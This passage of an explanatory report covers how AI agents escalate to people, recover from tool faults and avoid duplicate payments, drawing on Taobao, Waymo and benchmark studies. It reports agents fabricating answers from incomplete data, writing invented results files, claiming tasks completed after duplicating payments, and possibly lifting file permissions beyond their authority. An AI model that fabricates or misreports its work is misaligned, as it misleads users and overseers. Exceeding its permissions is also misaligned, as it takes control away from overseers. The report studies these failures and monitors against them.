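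The interruption rate can't replace an audit because it depends on how people supervise. New users interrupted in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, although experienced users probably got better results. Experienced users also more often let the agent run without approving each action, in over 40% of sessions compared with roughly 20% for new users. A new user who approves each action can refuse a bad one without interrupting, and a user who has left the room can't interrupt at all. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December while success on the hardest tasks doubled. This suggests the agent needed less help, but people may also have watched it less closely.

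Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls by agents that its customers had built. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and 0.8% seemed irreversible, such as an email to a customer. Anthropic can't see whether that person read the action before approving it, or whether someone else checked it later, so the 73% doesn't measure good escalation. The 0.8% is more useful to an auditor because, at that rate, 9,000 actions would include about 72 that seem irreversible, few enough to review every one.

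### What happens after an escalation

A justified escalation can still end badly. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports how such cases turned out in a field experiment on Taobao, the main shopping platform of the Chinese company Alibaba. In August 2024, Alibaba used employee IDs to randomly assign 647 customer-service workers to two groups. For two weeks, people handled every chat. Then 302 of the workers supervised an AI agent for 17 days, while the other 345 carried on as before.

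The agent handled only standardised issues, which made up 5.8% of the 680,676 chats in the study. Supervisors handled all other chats and could take over from the agent whenever they chose. A monitoring algorithm also transferred chats to them when the request exceeded the agent's abilities (a technical escalation) or when the customer seemed frustrated or doubtful (an emotional escalation).

On standardised issues, the agent and its supervisors finished chats about 15% faster than workers without the agent, but customers rated the chats 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. Customers came back about the same issue within seven days roughly as often as before, though an analysis of hourly instead of daily data showed a significant increase. On the remaining chats, which people handled from start to finish, the supervisors' ratings rose by 0.09 points. The supervisors also switched away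 from these chats less often, so the agent had apparently freed some of their attention.

Wang and colleagues then took the 11,069 chats that the agent had started and matched each one with a similar chat that a person had handled entirely. The table shows the differences between the two groups. An asterisk marks a difference that could easily be due to chance.

| Type of chat | Chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
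|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation | 4,879 | +21% | +0.4 points* | −0.01* |
| Emotional escalation | 954 | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Supervisor took over unprompted | 1,362 | +10% | −3.2 points* | −0.52 |
| No escalation | 3,874 | −48% | −0.6 points* | −0.86 |

The paper's text gives a 40.8% increase in duration for emotional escalations, but that figure is a difference in logarithms and corresponds to an increase of about 50%.

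After technical escalations, people made up for the agent's limits, though this took some extra time. Emotional escalations went much worse. They usually came late in the chat, when the customer was already frustrated, whereas supervisors who took over unprompted did so earlier and lost less goodwill. Given how far things had gone, handing a frustrated customer to a person may have been right every time, but doing so sooner would have been better.

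Wang and colleagues also suggest that workers tried less hard when a chat seemed beyond saving. Workers averaged 8.9 messages after an emotional escalation, compared with 10.0 after a technical one, and scored lower for seeking information and offering solutions, though not for empathy. These differences are fairly small, and a worker who joins late may have less left to do. The paper mentions a quality bonus only for chats outside the agent's scope, so workers may have had little financial reason to win back an angry customer.

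The table doesn't show how much of the damage came from the timing, because Alibaba randomised workers rather than escalations. Every emotional escalation involves a customer who seemed frustrated or doubtful, while the matched human-handled chats include many calm customers. Matching on customer, worker and chat characteristics is unlikely to remove that difference, and some of the frustrated customers would have given anyone a low rating. Supervisors may also have chosen to take over chats they thought they could save. An experiment that randomly varied how early the algorithm flagged chats would better measure the effect of timing.

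The experiment also gives some evidence about missed escalations. Supervisors started 1,362 of the 7,195 escalations, or 19%, in chats that the algorithm had not yet flagged. Some of these takeovers may have been needless, and the algorithm might have flagged others a few messages later, but a service that relied on its algorithm alone would have missed or delayed the rest. Low ratings are a poor way to find the remaining misses. Customers rated the unescalated chats much lower than human-handled ones but came back no more often, and Wang and colleagues think they just disliked the agent's style. That style has probably changed a good deal since 2024.

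### When reviewers fall behind

An escalation can also end badly because nobody is free to deal with it. Suppose 50 cases arrive an hour and clerks can clear 40. The backlog grows by 10 cases an hour. After three hours, 30 cases are waiting, and a new one waits 30/40 of an hour, or 45 minutes. If arrivals then fall to 30 an hour, the clerks need another three hours to clear the backlog.

Daily averages hide this. Three hours at 50 cases an hour and five hours at 30 come to 300 cases in an eight-hour day. That is an average of 37.5 an hour, which is within the clerks' capacity, so a manager who looked only at the average would conclude that the shop has enough clerks.

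Needless escalations can cause the whole backlog, making customers with justified cases wait. If 30% of escalations are needless, as in the example above, then 15 of the 50 cases an hour didn't need a clerk. The clerks can handle 40 an hour, so they could keep up with the other 35, apart from short queues when several arrive together.

The length of the queue can also change whether an escalation is justified. For the $40 parcel and $5 check, the assistant should ask an infallible clerk whenever its confidence is below 87.5%. If a 45-minute wait costs the shop $4 in lost goodwill, asking costs $9 and the threshold falls to 77.5%. At 80% confidence, the assistant should therefore ask if a clerk is free but pay without asking if the wait is 45 minutes. Both the assistant and an auditor need to know how long the queue was at the time. While a backlog lasts, each additional case also makes every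 later one wait a minute and a half longer, a delay the assistant overlooks if it considers each case separately.

### Driverless taxis in a power cut

Escalations are harder to handle when one event makes many systems ask for help at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected almost a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes also ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog that delayed the answers.

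Waymo (2026) reported in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the service, that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They had no notable problems for the first few hours, but at about 5 pm requests rose well above their usual level and answers took longer. Some cars stood waiting at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 pm.

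The 829 Waymo cars logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, almost two each on average, and drove on by themselves after more than 96% of them. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a hearing summary from SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, both mistakenly describe these stops as more than 1,500 stalled taxis. The total isn't a count of escalations, since it includes some cars that were only stuck in traffic. Waymo says that without an expert review of each stop, it can't always tell whether the car needed the help it received. The number of needless requests is therefore unknown, even though this is one of the best-documented incidents of its kind.

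The delays affected people outside the cars. According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), an immobilised Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service, as we would expect if a backlog takes time to clear.

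Even these counts miss some incidents. SFMTA explains that the city keeps its records to run emergency and transport services, not to study driverless cars, and that staff put emergencies ahead of paperwork. Waymo's information was also incomplete, since it knew of only two incidents in which first responders moved stranded cars, while the responders documented at least four.

A single car's request for help seems sensible when an answer usually comes quickly and a mistake could cause a crash, but hundreds of cars faced the same kind of uncertainty on the same evening. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 remote staff were on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars. If staffing was similar in December, simultaneous requests from a tenth of the 829 cars would have occupied all of them, leaving nobody for other cities. Waymo says it can increase staffing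 when demand rises. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the outage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. This should shorten the queue, but cars could now cross some intersections where they should have asked, replacing needless escalations with missed ones. The figure of 7,000 crossings can't rule this out, because a crossing can be dangerous without causing a crash. Waymo could check by having experts review a random sample of the crossings its cars made without asking, with a larger share sampled at the busiest intersections.

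A quick answer from a person can also be wrong. Every company that Senator Edward Markey asked about remote assistance claimed that its driving system would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff, but his office points out that a federal investigation into an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on this claim. If a car requests help when it needs it and then acts on bad advice, the escalation was justified and the help was at fault.

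### Deciding which incidents to report to authorities

Companies face a similar decision about whether to tell the authorities when something goes wrong with an AI system. The incidents they don't report are hard to count for the same reason as the assistant's missed escalations. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for this decision, drawing on AI laws and on rules from health, finance and nuclear safety, and applies them to ten documented incidents.

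The criteria ask:

- whether AI helped to cause the incident
- whether the incident is outside the scope of the rules, as military uses may be
- whether it belongs to a short list that always requires escalation, such as AI help with a biological weapon
- whether it shares a cause with earlier incidents
- what kind of harm occurred and how severe it was
- whether it could spread across borders
- whether it caused irreversible harm across borders
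- whether it was a near miss that revealed a wider weakness

Under the criteria, an incident is escalated for international coordination, prompts a lower-level alert, or is discarded. Five incidents were escalated, two prompted an alert and three were discarded. The criteria worked best for separate, severe events with a clear cause, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code.

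They worked less well for harm that builds up from many small events. At its peak, the chatbot Grok's image generator produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who hadn't consented. A single image might count as minor or moderate on a five-level severity scale, so a system that assesses each one separately would never escalate. Gomez and colleagues grouped the images as one incident, which their criteria allow, and escalated it. But they also report that the incident never reached level 4 (severe) in any single category of harm under the scale's quantified descriptions. The decision to escalate therefore seems to rest partly on judgment, and other assessors might have decided differently.

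The same problem affects conversations about health. Gomez and colleagues cite an OpenAI disclosure that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. No single conversation marks the start of such an incident, and the severity scale does not fit distress or emotional dependence well. Anthropic has published figures on conversations that may leave users disempowered, but its category overlaps only partly with OpenAI's. Without a shared definition, nobody can add the companies' figures or tell which service has the bigger problem.

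Some gaps in reporting come from the laws' own triggers. Gomez and colleagues read the EU's AI Act and SB 53, California's law on the most advanced models, as mostly requiring reports only after harm has occurred. A developer may see its model help someone with a weapon but have no way to learn what that person did next. SB 53's numerical thresholds are high, at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The AI Act's threshold of "serious harm to a person's health" has no number, so a developer can't easily test its data against it. The EU's rules for digital failures in finance use lower, measurable thresholds, such as an incident that affects more than 100,000 clients, and require firms to combine incidents that share a cause.

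One of the three discarded incidents was an alleged missed escalation. OpenAI's systems reportedly flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting, and the company allegedly didn't alert the authorities. Gomez and colleagues discarded the case because AI didn't cause the shooting, which follows from their definition of an AI incident. But criteria of this kind can exclude a company's failure to pass on a warning. The researchers also discarded an alleged ricin plot because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part, although a report may be most useful while that is still uncertain.

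Ten incidents are too few to estimate how often the criteria fail, and Gomez and colleagues judged the results of criteria they had written themselves. Nine of the ten also appear in a public incident database. A reporting system most needs to catch incidents that never became public, and a test on known cases can't include them. Intelligence work, journalism and independent audits uncovered an influence campaign in the sample, so even complete data from AI companies would not have revealed it.

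For harms that never stop, Gomez and colleagues propose measuring the usual rate and escalating when it rises abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses. Waymo's new alert for a surge in requests works in much the same way. However, a baseline only reveals changes. If the refund assistant had missed 180 escalations every month since its first day, 180 would be the baseline, and the shop would still need an audit to discover the missed escalations.

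## Noticing a fault and finding another way

Many escalations begin with a failed tool, and an agent that can work around the failure doesn't need to escalate. Suppose the refund assistant requests a parcel's tracking record from the carrier and receives only the first of two pages. Yesterday's scan is on the second page, so the parcel appears to have gone nine days without a scan. To recover, the assistant has to notice that the record is incomplete, identify the cause, choose another action (such as requesting the second page), and check that it now has the full record. If it can't get the rest, it has to report that the record is incomplete instead of using it to decide the refund.

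As with adaptation to a lasting change, testers need to score noticing a fault and finding another way separately because the remedies differ. An assistant that never notices a gap in its data needs a check on incoming data, while one that notices the gap but keeps requesting the same page may need a list of other sources. Unlike a lasting change, a fault may disappear by itself, so retrying is sometimes right.

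### Setting up a fault

To inject faults, testers usually put a small program between the agent and its tools. The program passes most calls through, but for some it returns an error, delays the result or alters it. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) describes one that lets the tester choose separately what goes wrong, how long it lasts and which tools it affects.

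A transient fault affects one call, a permanent fault recurs on every call, and an intermittent fault comes and goes. Retrying gets past a transient fault but not a permanent one, where the agent must switch tools or stop. Faults also differ in visibility. A loud fault, such as a timeout, produces an error message, while a silent fault, such as the missing page, looks like a normal result.

Testers who leave how long a fault lasts to chance can't tell good judgment from luck. An assistant that retries blindly looks robust if the tracking service works again on the next call. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets in advance whether retrying can work, whether the agent has to switch to an equivalent tool, or whether no route remains. Success rates fell in 69 of 70 combinations of model and task set, by up to 46.7 percentage points. However, the faults were deliberately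 frequent, with a 40% chance of one on each call to a working tool, up to five per task.

A fault set for a particular tool occurs only if the agent calls that tool. In 55 of Iannillo and colleagues' 450 runs with faults switched on, no fault occurred, in some cases because the agent answered without using any tool. The average task score fell by 60% across all the runs but by 67% when those 55 were excluded, so an agent that guesses instead of calling a tool can look resilient. ToolMaze, the benchmark in *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), reduces this problem. When several tools can do the same job, it applies the fault to whichever one the agent calls first.

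Iannillo and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 57,240 discussions from public projects that provide tools for agents, to make their mix of faults realistic. About 71% of the resulting faults are explicit errors and 91% are permanent. The real share of permanent faults is probably lower, because people rarely report a glitch that disappears within a minute. With this mix, the average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and a model with 120 billion parameters kept no larger share of its score than one with 20 billion. The comparison covers only two models from one family, so it doesn't establish that size never helps.

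Faults can also start inside the model. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) corrupted models' weights. The agents still completed 3.3% to 25.9% of the runs in which they produced malformed tool calls.

### Loud and silent faults

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) separately measured whether models noticed a fault, changed course and recovered. In 1,920 trials, six models worked on 24 multi-step tasks in simulated environments such as a file system, a travel-booking service and a trading platform. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and the thinking and instruct versions of Qwen3. None was among the strongest models of late 2026, so the paper's percentages may not hold for newer agents.

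Each faulted trial was meant to contain one of four faults: a tool timed out, disappeared, rejected a parameter as if its name had changed, or returned a plausible but wrong value, such as a list with an item missing. Only the wrong value came without an error message. Kraishan excluded 226 trials in which the planned fault never occurred. A judge model, which wasn't told whether there was a fault, used the agent's next message to classify whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

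| Condition | Agent reported a problem | Same final state as a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Overall, agents reported a problem after 91.3% of loud faults and 58.8% of silent ones, but also in 26.8% of trials in which the tool had worked correctly. If they made such false reports equally often in the faulted trials, they noticed only (58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8), or about 44%, of the silent faults. The same correction gives 88% for loud ones. Timeouts and wrong values are the fairest comparison, because both typically occurred at the second step, while the other two faults came later.

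In these figures, an agent counted as noticing a fault only if it mentioned the fault in writing. The judge agreed with a human on 86% of the 92 trials that both labelled.

A baseline matters even more for measuring recovery, because the models act differently from run to run. A trial counted as recovered if it left the environment in the same state as a fault-free run of the same task by the same model. Trials with a timeout did so 59.6% of the time, while two fault-free runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. The timeout therefore accounts for about four points at most, which could easily be chance, and the same is true of renamed parameters and wrong values. Only a missing tool clearly lowered the rate, by 23 points.

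Kraishan describes a missing tool as the only fault that retrying cannot fix, but also states that calls after a fault behave normally. If the tool became available again, some agents may have given up on it too early.

The 60.4% for wrong values is less reassuring than it looks, because the comparison covers only what the agent changed. If the refund assistant reads a wrong delivery date and passes it on to the customer, the shop's database ends up the same as if the date had been right.

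Among trials with the same kind of fault, agents that noticed the fault recovered somewhat more often than those that didn't, although part of that difference came from which models noticed it. Across all kinds of fault, agents recovered in 55.6% of the trials in which they noticed the fault and 55.7% of those in which they didn't. These averages hide the difference because they mix missing tools, which are easy to notice and hard to work around, with wrong values, which are hard to notice and rarely affect the final state.

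The reasoning models reported faults 9.3 points less often than their counterparts from the same family, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Both groups recovered about equally often. Kraishan also told the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check after every call whether the result was what they expected. Across the two versions, the share of silent faults reported was 60.6% without this instruction and 59.6% with it, so the instruction made no measurable difference.

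Zhu and colleagues had more success with a prompt that prepares agents for tool failures. They tested newer models on 400 ToolMaze tasks, each with one or several paths to the goal.

| Success rate | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | With failure prompt | Gemini 3.1 Pro | With failure prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 77.00% | 76.25% | 71.25% | 68.75% |
| Loud, transient | 49.00% | 75.50% | 59.75% | 65.25% |
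| Loud, permanent | 27.00% | 39.50% | 30.00% | 42.50% |
| Silent, transient | 5.75% | 27.75% | 6.75% | 43.25% |
| Silent, permanent | 6.00% | 25.25% | 9.00% | 34.00% |

Without the prompt, both models failed more than nine in ten tasks with a silent fault, even when repeating the call would have returned the right value. The prompt raised their success rates on these tasks several-fold and barely changed results on tasks without faults. Differences in tasks and scoring may explain why it helped when Kraishan's instruction didn't. Even with the prompt, both models did far worse with silent faults than with working tools.

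An agent that notices a silent fault still has to find another way to complete its task. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) describes software that checks tool results and attaches a note when one breaks a rule, such as a stock count below zero. On ToolMaze, a note that only warned of the problem did not improve the agents' success rate, but one that also listed tools that could help did.

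### Confident answers from incomplete data

An agent that can't finish a task should admit it. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested whether agents do. Four models worked on 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, and each task had more than one route to the answer. Across 2,100 runs, each with one of nine faults, a judge model compared the final answer with the known correct one and classed it as correct, fabricated (wrong or unsupported but stated as fact) or an honest failure (the agent reported that it couldn't get the data, or gave no result).

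| Model | Correct | Honest failure | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 26.9% | 5.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 18.1% | 19.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 48.4% | 18.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 55.2% | 25.9% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated answers more than three times as often. An operator who counted only correct answers would see little difference between them.

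The fabrication rate also varied with the kind of fault. Agents fabricated answers in 38.3% of runs in which a tool returned incomplete data, but in only 15.3% of runs in which the operating system refused access to a file. In one case, an agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported a total revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750. Calling this fabrication is harsh, because the agent only added up the rows it received. The category combines unwitting errors of this kind with invented numbers, although the two need different remedies.

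To confirm that the content of the result was responsible, Kaynar and colleagues kept the same failing call and changed only what it returned. Incomplete data led to fabrication in 35.2% of runs and an explicit refusal in 16.0%. They call the mechanism silent ingestion, meaning the agent accepts the bad data as soon as it arrives and builds on it. When they removed the agents' written reasoning, correct answers stayed at about 46%, but fabrications rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. Reasoning therefore seems to help an agent hold back a bad answer. Kraishan's reasoning models reported fewer faults, but Kraishan mostly compared separately trained models, whereas this experiment compared the same models with and without written reasoning.

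Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor. After an error appears, a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviews each step and can suggest a correction. Before the agent submits its answer, ordinary code checks whether any of the answer's main values appear in the tool results and recalculates sums, averages and counts. If the answer contains no value to check, the agent has to restate its result. The second model judges only whether the answer addresses the original question. If a check fails, the agent can revise its answer once.

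The researchers moved most of the final check into code because an earlier version, which asked a model whether the answer was fabricated, often rejected correct answers. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones.

With the monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and fabrications fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Claude Haiku 4.5 was an exception, with correct answers falling by 5.7 points and fabrications by 6.9 points. The monitor is a stronger model than any of the agents, so some of the improvement may come from its suggestions during the task rather than from its checks.

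The reviewing model helped least with incomplete data, where fabrications fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It responds only to errors, and a truncated table doesn't produce one. The code then confirms that the total matches the rows the agent received. A check could catch this mistake only if it included the expected number of rows. An instruction never to invent values reduced fabrications overall, to 13.7%, but not with incomplete data, because an agent that hasn't detected the gap doesn't recognize its values as invented.

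### The same error in a different place

When an agent receives an error message, it has to retry the call, correct it or stop. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) found that this choice depends partly on where the message appears in the conversation. They tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, using software that always gives the same output for the same input. The run-to-run variation behind Kraishan's 63.3% therefore couldn't affect the comparison, although agents in ordinary use do vary between runs.

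Tool errors normally appear in the tool's own result. When a temporary error appeared there, five of the six models in the first study repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. When a note in the user's message restated the error instead, the same five models almost always responded correctly, both to temporary errors and to errors they could fix by changing the call. Adding a sentence of guidance, for example that retrying should work, also helped most models.

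However, that version of the note also deleted the failed call from the conversation, and Llama-3.1-8B then kept calling tools after errors that it couldn't fix. It didn't stop in any of 60 cases, even when told "Do not call any tool again". When the note was instead placed in a new user message after the failed call, it stopped in 59. The larger Llama-3.3-70B stopped correctly in 95% of cases with the ordinary error message, 2% when the failed call was missing and 100% with the note in a new message. On the other models, the two kinds of note performed about equally well on average, so a developer who chose between them without testing a Llama model would have missed the problem.

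A better next action doesn't always lead to a completed task. With the note in a new message, success on ToolMaze's loud faults rose by 14.2 points for smaller models and 10.5 for larger ones, but Kraishan's tasks showed no measurable gain. The software had to infer the type of error from its wording and gave the correct guidance for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's loud faults. Agents that received guidance based on the exact type of fault did another 17 to 19 points better, even though that guidance appeared in the tool's result, which was the less effective position in the earlier tests.

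The note also made a coding agent more truthful in a small test where it had to fetch data from a service that refused access. With the note, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without it, the agent wrote a results file, whose contents were necessarily invented, in 33% of runs with Qwen3-8B and 50% with Qwen3-32B. These percentages are rough because there were only six tasks per model. Guidance to retry is unsafe for tools such as payments, where a repeated call may pay twice.

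### Why advice needs a neutral control

Advice after a failure usually comes with another chance to act, and the extra chance may help by itself. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) uses a neutral message to separate the effect of the advice from that of the extra chance. Agents had to read files, create an issue, write a report and verify the result in GitLab, a system for managing software projects. The prompt supplied the text of the issue and the report, so the tasks tested whether agents could carry out a procedure rather than whether they could write. The faults included temporary limits on requests, server errors and a false confirmation that the result had passed its check.

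An agent that tried to finish with a required step missing could receive one more turn with one of two messages. The advice message listed the unfinished steps and explained how to proceed. The neutral message began, "Take one more ordinary turn using the existing task and conversation."

In an earlier experiment in the same study, GPT-4o mini met all the requirements in 44 of 144 runs with neither message, 89 with advice and 93 with the neutral message. The advice therefore added nothing beyond what both messages provided, such as an extra turn and a hint that the work wasn't finished. Without the neutral message for comparison, the advice would have seemed to double the model's success.

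The main comparison covered 1,944 planned runs, a third of them under an older version of the advice. Gupta compared the advice with the neutral message in matched pairs of runs.

| Model | Complete pairs | Only advice succeeded | Only neutral succeeded | Difference, points | Possible range, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 216 | 2 | 20 | −8.33 | −8.33 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 209 | 8 | 8 | 0.00 | −3.24 to +1.39 |
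| GPT-4.1 | 188 | 3 | 1 | +1.06 | −4.63 to +11.11 |

Some runs never finished or had an unclear outcome. The last column gives the lowest and highest differences that those runs could have produced. For GPT-4.1, the range is so wide that advice could have been quite harmful or very helpful.

All 20 of GPT-4o mini's losses involved a rate limit that lasted one or five seconds. After receiving the advice, the agent still had its tools but called none of them and reported that it couldn't finish. The advice ended with "If any required step remains blocked, report incomplete." That sentence may have led the agent to give up on a limit that would have cleared within seconds, but Gupta didn't test the sentence's effect separately.

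Gupta later revised the recovery policy and combined the advice with information about which actions had actually taken place. On six new tasks, GPT-4o mini produced the correct issue and report in 161 of 192 runs, versus 142 with the neutral message. One advised run had an unknown outcome, so the gain is between 9.90 and 10.42 percentage points. The gain may come from the information as much as from the advice. The new tasks closely resembled the old ones, so it is unclear how far the improvement would carry over to other work.

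The much newer GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had no room to improve on a related set of tasks because they already completed every recoverable case with a known outcome. Bad advice can still harm stronger models. In a separate experiment with GPT-6.1 Sol, the earlier advice turned 17 successes into failures and no failures into successes. All 17 failures occurred during bursts of server errors.

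Gupta's measure of full success also requires the agent to follow the procedure. In 318 runs of the main comparison, the agent ended with the correct issue and report but failed the full requirements, nearly always because it had skipped required reading. Even in the 32 fault-free runs with the neutral message, GPT-4.1 always reached the correct state but met all the requirements in only 17. An agent can therefore score low because it skips steps, even if it can recover from faults.

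### Whether stopping counts as success

Sometimes there is no other way to complete the task, and the best the refund assistant can do is tell the customer that the tracking service is down. Benchmarks differ in how they score this response. ToolMaze counts it as a success if the task has no alternative path. AgentFaultBench includes runs in which the agent loses a permission it needs, and scores them as failures even though Gupta accepts that stopping and reporting may be appropriate. Chen and colleagues tested agents only on solvable tasks, because the existing graders give no credit for stopping. They also avoided rewarding stopping in training, in case agents learned to stop too soon.

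Suppose two assistants each face 100 tasks with a fault. A route remains in 80 of them and none in the other 20.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Completed, of 80 with a route | 64 | 56 |
| Stopped and reported truthfully, of 20 without | 4 | 19 |
| Success if stopping never counts | 64% | 56% |
| Success if stopping counts when no route remains | 68% | 75% |

If stopping never counts as success, A scores higher, even though it misleads the customer or keeps trying in 16 of the 20 hopeless cases. If correct stops count, B scores higher, but an assistant that gives up after every error would still score 20%. Correct stops deserve credit because training an agent on completion alone doesn't reward an honest report over an invented answer. But a combined score obscures these differences, so testers should report the completion and correct-stop rates separately, along with how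 often the agent gives up while a route remains.

It isn't always obvious whether an agent has another route to its goal. Every task in Kaynar and colleagues' study had one, but when the operating system refused access to a file, agents found the correct answer in only 6.6% of runs and reported an honest failure in 78.1%. When the researchers allowed agents to change the file's permissions, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. In a real company, somebody may have restricted that file on purpose, and an agent that lifted the restriction would exceed its authority. Before judging that an agent gave up too early, a tester therefore has to decide which routes it was allowed to take.

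## Repairing effects outside the system

If the bank sends the refund assistant's $80 payment but the confirmation gets lost, resending the payment order pays the customer twice. The assistant's closing message says it has refunded the customer, which is still true, so anyone who reads only that message will think the task went well. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine models on cases like this in simulated services. In 90% of the 1,279 runs that produced a duplicate effect, the agent reported the task as completed.

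A tester therefore has to check the customer's account as well as the message. The current balance isn't enough, because if the assistant notices the mistake and takes back $80, the balance ends up right even though the customer may have spent the money in between. Only the payment history shows this. The tester also has to check the shop's order record, because it may still be marked "unpaid" when the history shows exactly one payment, and a clerk may then pay again the next day.

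### Losing the confirmation

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) checks both the final state and the history. One program inspects the databases and files at the end of a run, and another records every tool call and whether it changed anything. A run passes only if the final state is right and every required effect happened exactly once.

The main study uses 12 workflows, such as renewing a subscription, changing a database and paging an engineer. Each trial pairs two runs with the same random seed, and in one of them the confirmation of a completed change never arrives. Two models, two agent frameworks, three recovery methods and 20 repetitions bring the total to 2,880 pairs.

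Agents succeeded without the fault in 2,406 of 2,880 pairs (83.54%). In 1,124 of those, they also succeeded with the fault, so the conditional recovery rate was 46.72%. Dividing by all 2,880 pairs instead would give 39.03%, but it would count 474 failures as effects of the lost confirmation even though they also happened without it.

Naive retry, the simplest recovery method, repeats a call up to three times after any error. It duplicated an effect in 53.33% of trials, but that average depends heavily on the choice of services. Three workflows always recovered under naive retry, including one that creates a release tag in Git, a version-control system that rejects a second tag with the same name. Five workflows never recovered, because their services accepted every repeated call. The recovery rate would have been much higher for the same agents if the benchmark had included more services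 like Git.

### Idempotency keys

An idempotency key is a label that identifies a request. The server stores the key with the result, and if the key arrives again, the server returns the stored result without acting a second time. The refund assistant could attach the key "refund-4417" to its payment order and safely resend the order after a timeout, as long as the bank checks keys and the assistant reuses that key.

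In the main study, attaching keys raised conditional recovery from 42.77% to 53.49%, a gain of 10.72 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.00 to 24.23 points, and the p-value after correction for multiple comparisons is 1.00, so the study doesn't establish a general advantage.

The gain is 86 extra recoveries, all from three of the 12 workflows. Subscription renewals account for 48, wire transfers for 28 and a database change for 10, although a uniqueness rule in the database may explain those 10. Sah and colleagues calculated the interval by repeatedly drawing 12 workflows at random, with replacement. About 3% of draws (0.75¹²) contain none of the three workflows and so show no gain, which is enough to put the lower end of a 95% interval at zero. Repeating each workflow 20 times doesn't change this, because it adds no new workflows.

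Keys worked on services that recognised them, but only three of the 12 did. Sah and colleagues later added key checking to all 12 and tested two newer models. Conditional recovery rose from 33.20% to 97.24%, with no duplicates in 960 trials. In 17 of the 21 remaining failures, the model's provider returned an error or an invalid response before the agent had called any tool.

### Who decides to retry

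The two models in the main study, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, are small, and the software around them imposed the retry rule. The results therefore can't show whether a capable model would have checked for the first payment before sending another.

Testing Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 didn't settle this, because the rule stayed in place. With naive retry, the newer models succeeded in 81.04% and 77.08% of fault-free runs, but their conditional recovery rates were only 21.08% and 21.89%. Keys raised the combined rate by 11.73 percentage points, but the increase narrowly missed statistical significance after correction (p = 0.053).

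Li let the models decide how to respond when a confirmation was lost. Six frontier models, told to perform every action exactly once, duplicated an effect in 0.5% of these runs, because they usually checked what had happened before trying again. Two weaker models duplicated an effect in 18%. When Li added automatic retries that the model couldn't see, which many software libraries use by default, the share of runs in which every effect occurred exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

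The duplicate rate also depends on the instruction. On faults that a lookup can resolve, removing the sentence about acting exactly once raised the rate from 4% to 7% for frontier models and from 29% to 51% for weaker ones.

A fair test of this judgment needs cases in which the payment never went out as well as cases in which it did. UndoBench's main study includes only cases in which the payment went out, so refusing to retry is always safe there. One method that Sah and colleagues added later looks up the result before retrying. In seven workflows it couldn't access the result, declined to retry, and scored 100%. If the refund had never been sent, the same refusal would have left the customer without the money. Li tests both situations, with an identical timeout in each. When the request had never gone through, agents completed the task in 99% of runs and duplicated an effect in only 0.6%.

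### When checking isn't enough

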